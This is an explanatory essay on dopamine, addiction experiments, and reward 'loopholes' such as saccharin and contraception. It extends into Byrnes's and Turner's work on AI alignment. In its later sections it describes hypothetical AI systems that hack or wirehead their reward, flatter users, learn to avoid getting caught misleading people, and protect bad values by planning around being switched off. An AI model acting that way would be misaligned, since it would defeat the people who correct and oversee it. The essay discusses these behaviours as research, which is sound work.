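Sensitization also predicts a stronger response to other cues, and animals with a history of drug exposure respond more strongly to cues for tasty food. Dezfouli's model instead predicts weaker learning from natural rewards. Both could be right, since a cue can become more attractive to an animal even if the animal learns less from the food that follows. Neither the animal results nor the model shows which change keeps people taking drugs.

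### Mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons

Drugs have many effects besides raising dopamine. To isolate the effect of dopamine, Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with a laser. *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015) reported that this stimulation was enough to produce compulsive pressing.

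Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) describes a later, larger experiment with 109 mice. The mice could press for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks. The experimenters then added a brief foot shock to a random third of presses. About 60 percent of the mice kept pressing, and the other 40 percent largely stopped.

The two groups had received similar amounts of stimulation before the shocks began and had worked about equally hard for it. The number of neurons carrying the light-sensitive protein didn't predict which mice would persist. The groups differed in the pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) to the dorsal striatum. In the mice that persisted, activity in this pathway rose just before a press, and its connections onto striatal cells were stronger. In the mice that had stopped pressing, these connections were about as weak as in mice that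 had never used the lever.

Pascoli and colleagues then changed the strength of the connections. Mice that had given up began pressing despite the shocks after their connections were strengthened, and mice that had persisted pressed less after theirs were weakened. Both changes in behavior lasted six days. Inhibiting OFC neurons also reduced pressing, but only during the inhibition. These experiments are strong evidence that the connections help cause compulsive pressing.

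The split is a problem for any model in which the number of doses determines the outcome. In Redish's model, mice with the same history of stimulation would assign the same value to the lever, and that value would keep growing until it outweighed the shock. Yet when 26 mice went through three rounds of punishment over two months, their persistence in the first round correlated strongly with their persistence in the last (0.88). Forcing the teaching signal may be enough to start the process, but something else determines how persistent each mouse becomes.

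Nobody knows why some mice become compulsive and others don't. *Drugs of abuse* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that the mice were genetically identical, and the researchers suggest that each animal's life experience may have altered how its genes work. According to Nature News, the circuits linking the dopamine neurons to the dorsal striatum may already have differed before training. About one in five people move from controlled to compulsive use, according to Medical Xpress, well below the share in the mice.

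Later studies found a similar split. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to receive stimulation, and every third burst came with a shock. The mice divided into resistant and sensitive groups. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022) used cocaine instead of laser stimulation in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*. Only a fraction of the mice kept taking it under threat of shock, and those mice had stronger connections onto both D1 and D2 cells. This makes it less likely that the 2018 result was specific to laser stimulation.

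Researchers disagree about what the stronger connections do. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts the laser experiments, which suggest that the cortex gains influence over drug taking, with other evidence that habits take over as the prefrontal cortex loses control. Lüscher suggests that the answer may differ between seeking a drug and taking it. A habit is not always necessary for compulsive drug use. Rats that had to learn a new sequence of actions every day to get cocaine had no chance to turn any one sequence into a habit, but they still came to tolerate punishment to get the drug.

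Satiation limits animals' pursuit of dopamine stimulation less than their pursuit of natural rewards. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice pressing for stimulation did not slow down with satiation, whereas mice pressing for food do. The innate rule makes food less rewarding to a full animal, but the laser acts after that rule has been applied. The laser may also do more than produce a false prediction error. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that what rats represent when they receive stimulation depends on its frequency, so a mouse might also press because it values the stimulation itself.

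### Sweetness without calories

Rats don't always prefer cocaine to a natural reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* compares cocaine with water sweetened with saccharin. Rats worked harder for cocaine when each reward required more lever presses than the last, but preferred the sweet water when they could choose between the two. One explanation is that cocaine, as a stimulant, makes rats press more regardless of how much they value it. To let the stimulation wear off, the experimenters made another 23 rats wait ten minutes after each reward. With the wait, the rats worked as hard for saccharin as before, but their effort for cocaine fell to about the same level.

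In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats learn to run for saccharin, which gives them no energy, and keep running for it. Innate circuits reward the sweet taste itself, so saccharin keeps its value. If rats valued sweetness only because calories follow, that value should fall to zero.

Innate circuits also respond to sugar after the animal has swallowed it. In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues studied mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. With experience, these mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water, but they developed no such preference for water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. The mice must have learned the sugar's value from its effects after they drank it.

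This second reward lets values adjust. Suppose a sweet taste gives a reward of 1 and sugar in the gut gives another 1 a few minutes later. An animal raised on sugar expects a total of 2 from anything sweet. When it drinks a sweetener, the second reward doesn't arrive, and the error of −1 gradually lowers the sweetener's value toward 1. The animal should still drink the sweetener when nothing better is available, but choose sugar when it can have either.

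Mice behave similarly. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan and colleagues in Charles Zuker's laboratory gave mice a choice between bottles of sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. This preference depended on signals that the vagus nerve carries from the gut to the brainstem. The result is good evidence that animals learn the difference between sugar and sweetener, but it could be equally well explained by sugar gaining value or the sweetener losing it.

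The gut signal can be exploited too. Tan and colleagues found that mice also came to prefer a molecule that the body can't burn but that resembles glucose closely enough to activate the gut's sugar sensors. So the second reward depends on detecting a sugar-like molecule rather than on the energy the animal gets from it.

It is less clear whether sweeteners make animals expect fewer calories from sweet food in general. In 2008, Susan Swithers and Terry Davidson reported that rats eating yogurt sweetened with saccharin gained more weight than rats eating yogurt sweetened with glucose, and compensated less for the calories in other sweet food. They concluded that sweetness had become a less reliable sign of calories. But in 2016, Robert Boakes and colleagues found weight gain with glucose-sweetened yogurt and not with saccharin. Weight is also an indirect measure of a learned value, since it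 depends on everything else the rats eat and do.

### Sex without offspring

Sex produces no later signal comparable to the one from sugar in the gut. In 1951, Sheffield, Wulff and Backer let male rats run down an alley to a receptive female, then separated the pair before the male ejaculated. The males ran faster with training, although these encounters could never produce offspring. Innate circuits reward copulation because it led to offspring often enough in the past for that reward to evolve. They don't impose a penalty weeks later when no pups are born, so nothing corrects the learned value of running to the female.

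People use contraception to have sex without reproducing. This defeats the purpose for which the reward evolved, but it isn't a mistake on their part, just as a diet drink isn't a mistake for someone who wants sweetness without sugar. A "loophole" is a gap between the reward rule and the evolutionary advantage that produced it, and the gap may or may not harm the animal or person.

### Why accurate learning makes a loophole worse

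Suppose an animal can eat a root that gives a reward of 0.6 and nourishes it, or a sweet gel that gives a reward of 0.9 but doesn't nourish it. At first it values the root correctly, at 0.6, but the gel at only 0.3, so it eats the root and stays healthy. If it then tries the gel, with a learning rate of 0.5, the gel's value rises to 0.6 after one taste and 0.75 after two. From then on, the animal prefers the gel.

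As the animal kept tasting the gel, its learned value became more accurate and its diet got worse. The conditions that guarantee correct values, such as repeated visits and a stable world, also guarantee that the animal settles on the gel. Steven Byrnes makes this point about future AI systems in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, arguing that learning fits values to the whole reward function, including its errors.

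Better knowledge of the world can make the problem worse. People know enough chemistry to make saccharin, while a rat can exploit only the sweet things it finds. Hunger wouldn't necessarily drive the animal back to the root, because hunger can also make sweet tastes more rewarding. The gel loses its appeal only if innate circuits also respond to something that the root provides and the gel lacks.

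## Should learned values follow the reward signal closely?

The animal that chose between a nourishing root and a sweet gel ate well only as long as it undervalued the gel. Whether this was a fault depends on what learned values are supposed to match. Steven Byrnes distinguishes two possible answers, mainly for future AI systems that would learn the way he thinks brains do.

### Inner and outer alignment

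In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes defines inner alignment as agreement between the value a learner gives a plan and the reward the plan would actually bring. Outer alignment means that the reward rule gives more reward when the system does what its designer intended, and less when it doesn't.

An animal has no designer, but its need for food can stand in for the designer's intention:

| | Learned value of the gel | Reward from the gel | Inner alignment | What the animal eats |
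|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it tries the gel | 0.3 | 0.9 | Poor | Root, worth 0.6 |
| After many tastes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Good | Gel |

Outer alignment is poor in both rows, because the rule always gives more reward for the gel than for the root.

The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). That paper describes evolution as the training process and the whole brain as what it trains. Byrnes instead compares the genome to a program's code and treats learning within one lifetime as the training. Contraception is a failure of inner alignment in the paper's sense, because evolution "trained" people to reproduce and they want something else. In Byrnes's sense, it is closer to a failure of outer alignment, because the loophole is in the innate reward rule.

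Byrnes doesn't think perfect inner alignment is desirable. Suppose a system could break into its own reward source and turn it up to the maximum, which AI researchers call wireheading. No other plan would bring as much reward, so a learner with perfect inner alignment, whose values accurately predict reward, would rank this plan first. Byrnes instead proposes judging each change in a learner's values by whether it brings them closer to what the designer wanted, even if they then predict reward less accurately.

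### Too much updating and too little

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a new belief but no new desire, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it wants to do it again. The second kind keeps moving desires toward whatever the reward rule scores highly, and the first keeps revealing new ways to get it. Byrnes argues that any rule a designer can write down will also score some unwanted things highly. If the reward depends on people's approval, for example, a capable system could get more of it by forcing them to approve. He calls this outcome over-sculpting.

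Skalse, Howe and colleagues formalize the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a stand-in reward unhackable if increasing its expected amount can never decrease the expected amount of what the designer wants. Sweetness is a hackable stand-in for nourishment, because switching from root to gel raises the reward and lowers the nourishment. They also show that leaving terms out of a reward or ignoring fine distinctions usually doesn't make it safe. A hackable reward makes the bad outcome possible, but the learner still has to find it.

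One possible remedy is to let the system keep learning facts but stop updating its desires. Stopping early often helps in ordinary machine learning, where a network tends to learn the broad pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that it would help here, because the system may not learn the intended value first. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what the other person believes, but the second is more directly linked to something the system can observe, the other person's annoyance. If the system learns the second value first, stopping early would preserve that value instead of the intended one.

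The LessWrong post *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) is more open to early stopping. It suggests teaching good values to the critic, the part of an AI system that predicts reward, and then ending the critic's training before it learns to value reward itself. But the post's imagined chatbot learns to say what the user believes, which the post argues is about as simple to learn as honesty. If so, the critic may never reach a point where it has learned honesty but not yet learned something worse.

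Stopping also causes problems, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. One, which he considers minor, is that the final values depend on which experiences came first. The major one is that a desire is built on a concept, and concepts change as the learner finds out more. A believer whose main goal is to get into heaven may lose faith, and the goal then refers to nothing. An AI system that wants to do what its user wants may start out assuming that the user's wishes are consistent. When it discovers that they conflict, its goal doesn't determine which of them count.

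Byrnes thinks people handle the same difficulty by imagining the new situation and noticing how they feel about it, which draws on their innate reactions again. He suspects this makes phrases like "human flourishing" seem clearer than they are. Someone who asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing is partly asking whether it seems good to them. A system without those reactions would have only its old associations with the phrase. This is the best argument for letting reward keep changing values, since a frozen value can't adapt to a situation nobody foresaw.

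### Reward as a shaper of values

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions whether values move toward reward as reliably as this argument requires. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and that those thoughts are seldom about reward. Someone who goes out for pizza is thinking about friends, the shop and the slice, so the pleasure of eating makes those thoughts more influential next time. The person would come to want reward itself mainly if they had already been thinking about it.

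Turner and Quintin Pope developed this into a theory of human values. CHAI, the research center where Turner was then working, summarized it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), using the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens whatever led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. This forms a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active only in some situations.

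Turner also imagines an AI system that puts trash in a can, and a person who presses a button to reward it each time. Eventually the system learns what the button does. It could seize the button, but doing so would turn it into a system that presses buttons instead of picking up trash, and it has learned to care about trash. So it leaves the button alone, although it understands that pressing it would bring reward.

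This seems to contradict the proofs that learned values converge on the true ones. Turner replies that those proofs assume a learner that covers every situation, including ones a real agent would avoid. Suppose a drug worth 100 is 20 steps away, staying at home is worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An algorithm that updates every place will eventually value the journey at 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, and choose it over staying at home. An agent that learns only from what happens to it does not learn this value unless it has already made the trip.

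Turner partly acknowledges the argument's limits. He later added a note saying the essay is about algorithms that adjust behavior directly, without planning from a world model, although he expects its main lessons to apply more widely. Byrnes is writing about learners that do plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in 2024, reports that the writer Gwern has argued that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. It asks for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms do and which don't.

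Turner also offers a thought experiment that counts somewhat against his own view. If people had to choose between eating pizza without any pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, he guesses that most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. If his guess is right, people care about the feeling as well as the food, though he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the prediction error.

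He and Byrnes disagree less than this might suggest. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, too, the learner attaches value to the pizza or the friend and needs no concept of reward. Byrnes claims that, with continued experience, the learner will come to rank these things by the reward they bring. How closely its values follow reward then depends heavily on which experiences it allows itself to have.

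### Refusing a drug never tried

Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to get addicted. If he did smoke, his innate circuits would probably respond to nicotine with reward, and his value for cigarettes would rise. He rejects the idea of smoking because of his present values and what he knows about smokers, so he never gets that reward.

Byrnes avoids cigarettes because the reward from smoking would change what he wants. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and it requires an agent that can foresee changes in its own desires. A bird that passes up a sweet berry also misses a reward that would change its mind, but the bird has underestimated the berry, while Byrnes may be quite right about how rewarding cigarettes are. If smoking would bring him more reward overall than abstaining, his refusal is a failure of inner alignment, though few people would call it a mistake.

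Trying a drug once may not be enough to change someone's values. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, Peli Grietzer describes taking ketamine before studying math. The reward strengthened that choice, but Grietzer ended up more opposed to it after learning that its effects conflicted with something Grietzer already cared about.

The difference between cached and inferred value can explain this. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 5 and α is 0.1, so one dose raises its cached value from 0 to 0.5. The person also learns that evening that studying goes badly after taking the drug, an outcome they value at −3. Inference can use that fact immediately. If the two values are added, the total is −2.5, and the person doesn't take the drug again. But if they kept taking it anyway, its cached value would pass 3 at the ninth dose, and the total would become positive.

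The protection therefore depends on stopping early, and it would fail more badly with a drug whose cached value never levels off, as in Redish's model. It also depends on recognizing the harm in time, which is why Turner recommends keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand the consequences of addiction.

People can protect their current values from change whether or not those values are good. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign to prevent nuclear war who refuses a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer. Radical teenagers sometimes tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. By the same reasoning, someone with a prejudice could avoid the people who might change their mind. Whether an outsider would call this wise or stubborn depends on whether the person's present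 values are better than the ones that experience would have produced.

The danger with AI systems is that a badly trained one will protect its bad values. Early in training, a system's values are close to random, but it isn't capable enough to resist correction. Later it may be, so by then it must want people to keep correcting it. Byrnes calls this transition terrifying. In the January 2026 revision of his series, he adds that developers now fix a bad reward rule by training a system, watching what it does, switching it off and trying again. He expects that method to fail once a system can plan around being switched off.

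Even so, Byrnes considers resistance to change a strong tendency, not a certainty. People often welcome changes in their own desires and describe them as getting older and wiser, though he admits that this could be rationalization. He also stresses that learning continues throughout life. Whenever an agent enters an unfamiliar situation, the reward it gets there can correct its values, so only its values about situations it manages to avoid are shielded from correction. Someone who refuses cigarettes still eats, works and argues with friends every day, and their values about those things can still change.

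### Letting some values change and not others

A designer could block particular updates instead of updating every desire or none. In 2023 Byrnes outlined a plan to find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI system, manually give it a very high value, and prevent later learning from weakening that value. John Wentworth had proposed something similar the year before. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic, because the concept itself can still change while its value stays fixed.

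Byrnes thought that human compassion might suggest a better method. Suppose he could press a button that would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, but an AI system that loses reward only when someone catches it would learn to.

To explain the difference, Byrnes suggests that the human brain learns to recognize other people, and what they feel, with the help of innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. This learned recognition also responds to thoughts about absent people, but it updates only when someone is present. When no one is, α is 0, but the brain keeps using the prediction. The thought of a distant victim therefore still hurts, and getting away with harm many times doesn't weaken the reaction.

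One commenter replied that many people would keep pressing, and that dependence on others and the fear of getting caught do more than compassion does to restrain people. Byrnes agreed, but his argument requires only that some people refuse, since this proves that refusing is possible.

In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he had overstated the connection between paused updates and kindness. By itself, pausing updates leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The important factor in the Omega case is that the reward depends on believing that the aliens are happy, so the case is more about the reward rule than about how closely values follow it.

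The notes focus on two innate social rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Byrnes fears that a powerful AI system with only this reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward applies when the friend is thinking about you, and it can grow into pride in being honest or respecting other people's wishes.

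He isn't sure such pride would survive in a system too powerful for anyone to catch, because when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. But people sometimes care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't catch anyone.

The notes also restate Byrnes's 2025 argument as a dilemma. If values keep updating, new technology will eventually create situations where the reward rule no longer matches what its designers meant. If updating stops, the values lose their original meaning as knowledge grows. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept. For now, he leans toward continued updating, which is how people already live, and would trust the system to use foresight to preserve the values that matter most to it. This approach works the same way as his refusal to smoke and has the same weakness, because the system would need good values before it started protecting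 them.

### A fixed value with changing inputs

In the LessWrong account, a critic learns which patterns of activity in a separate world model are associated with reward. The world model also keeps learning, so the critic's values can change even if the critic itself is frozen. Drift in the cortex could change values stored in the striatum in a similar way.

Suppose the critic gives a weight of 1 to a single feature of the world model's activity. At first, that feature is 0.9 for an answer that helps the user and 0.4 for one that only flatters them. After the world model has learned more, the same feature is 0.6 for the helpful answer and 0.7 for the flattering one. The critic now assigns a higher value to the flattering answer, even though its weight is still 1.

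Byrnes expects future AI systems to have distinct but connected learned structures for beliefs and values, while Wentworth expects a single structure that contains both. Today's large language models have no separate critic, according to the LessWrong account, and their goal-directed reasoning starts from patterns in human writing. When beliefs and values share weights, learning a fact can change a value directly. Separate weights prevent this, but learning the fact can still change the value by changing the features that the critic takes as input.

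Keeping the reward source separate stops ordinary learning from rewriting the reward rule, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the critic has to stay trainable to learn from reward. According to the LessWrong account, one advantage of a separate critic is that researchers would know which component to inspect for the system's goals.

### Objections to the two subsystems

Byrnes's whole argument relies on dividing the brain into steering and learning subsystems. One commenter on the 2025 essay objected that much of morality comes from culture. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without much concern, and few people before the 18th century felt anything like the broad, impartial compassion of utilitarianism. On this view, people learn moral ideas as facts about the world, reason about them, and only later come to feel them.

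Byrnes answers that innate drives make people want to take in culture, especially from those they admire. Every moral movement, he says, draws on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, justice or spite. No movement has formed around whether trees have an even number of leaves. This reasonably explains why some ideas never catch on, but it is less helpful in explaining why one society keeps slaves and another abolishes slavery, when both presumably have the same innate drives. Byrnes accepts that the outcome is complicated and perhaps underdetermined.

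Another commenter argues that people learn most of their internal reward signals during life, so upbringing matters as much as the innate rule. Byrnes replies that pain and tasty food need no training, and that learned cues mostly reflect the surroundings. For example, if the smell of cheese stops predicting cheese, a mouse will generally unlearn the association quickly. He adds that identical twins have similar personalities even when they grow up in different families in the same country.

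The first part of this reply seems too confident, given the experiments on extinction and avoidance. Extinguished fears often return, and dogs that keep jumping to avoid a shock may never learn that it is off. The twin evidence is also indirect, because identical twins share the genes that shape their learning systems as well as those that shape their innate circuits.

Byrnes points out that the distinction between inner and outer alignment sometimes breaks down when reward depends on what the learner is thinking. For example, some people feel strong alarm at just the idea of a spider. If innate circuits are in defer mode, they accept this learned alarm, which then counts toward the person's reward. As a result, the person's prediction that a harmless garden spider will be unpleasant comes true every time.
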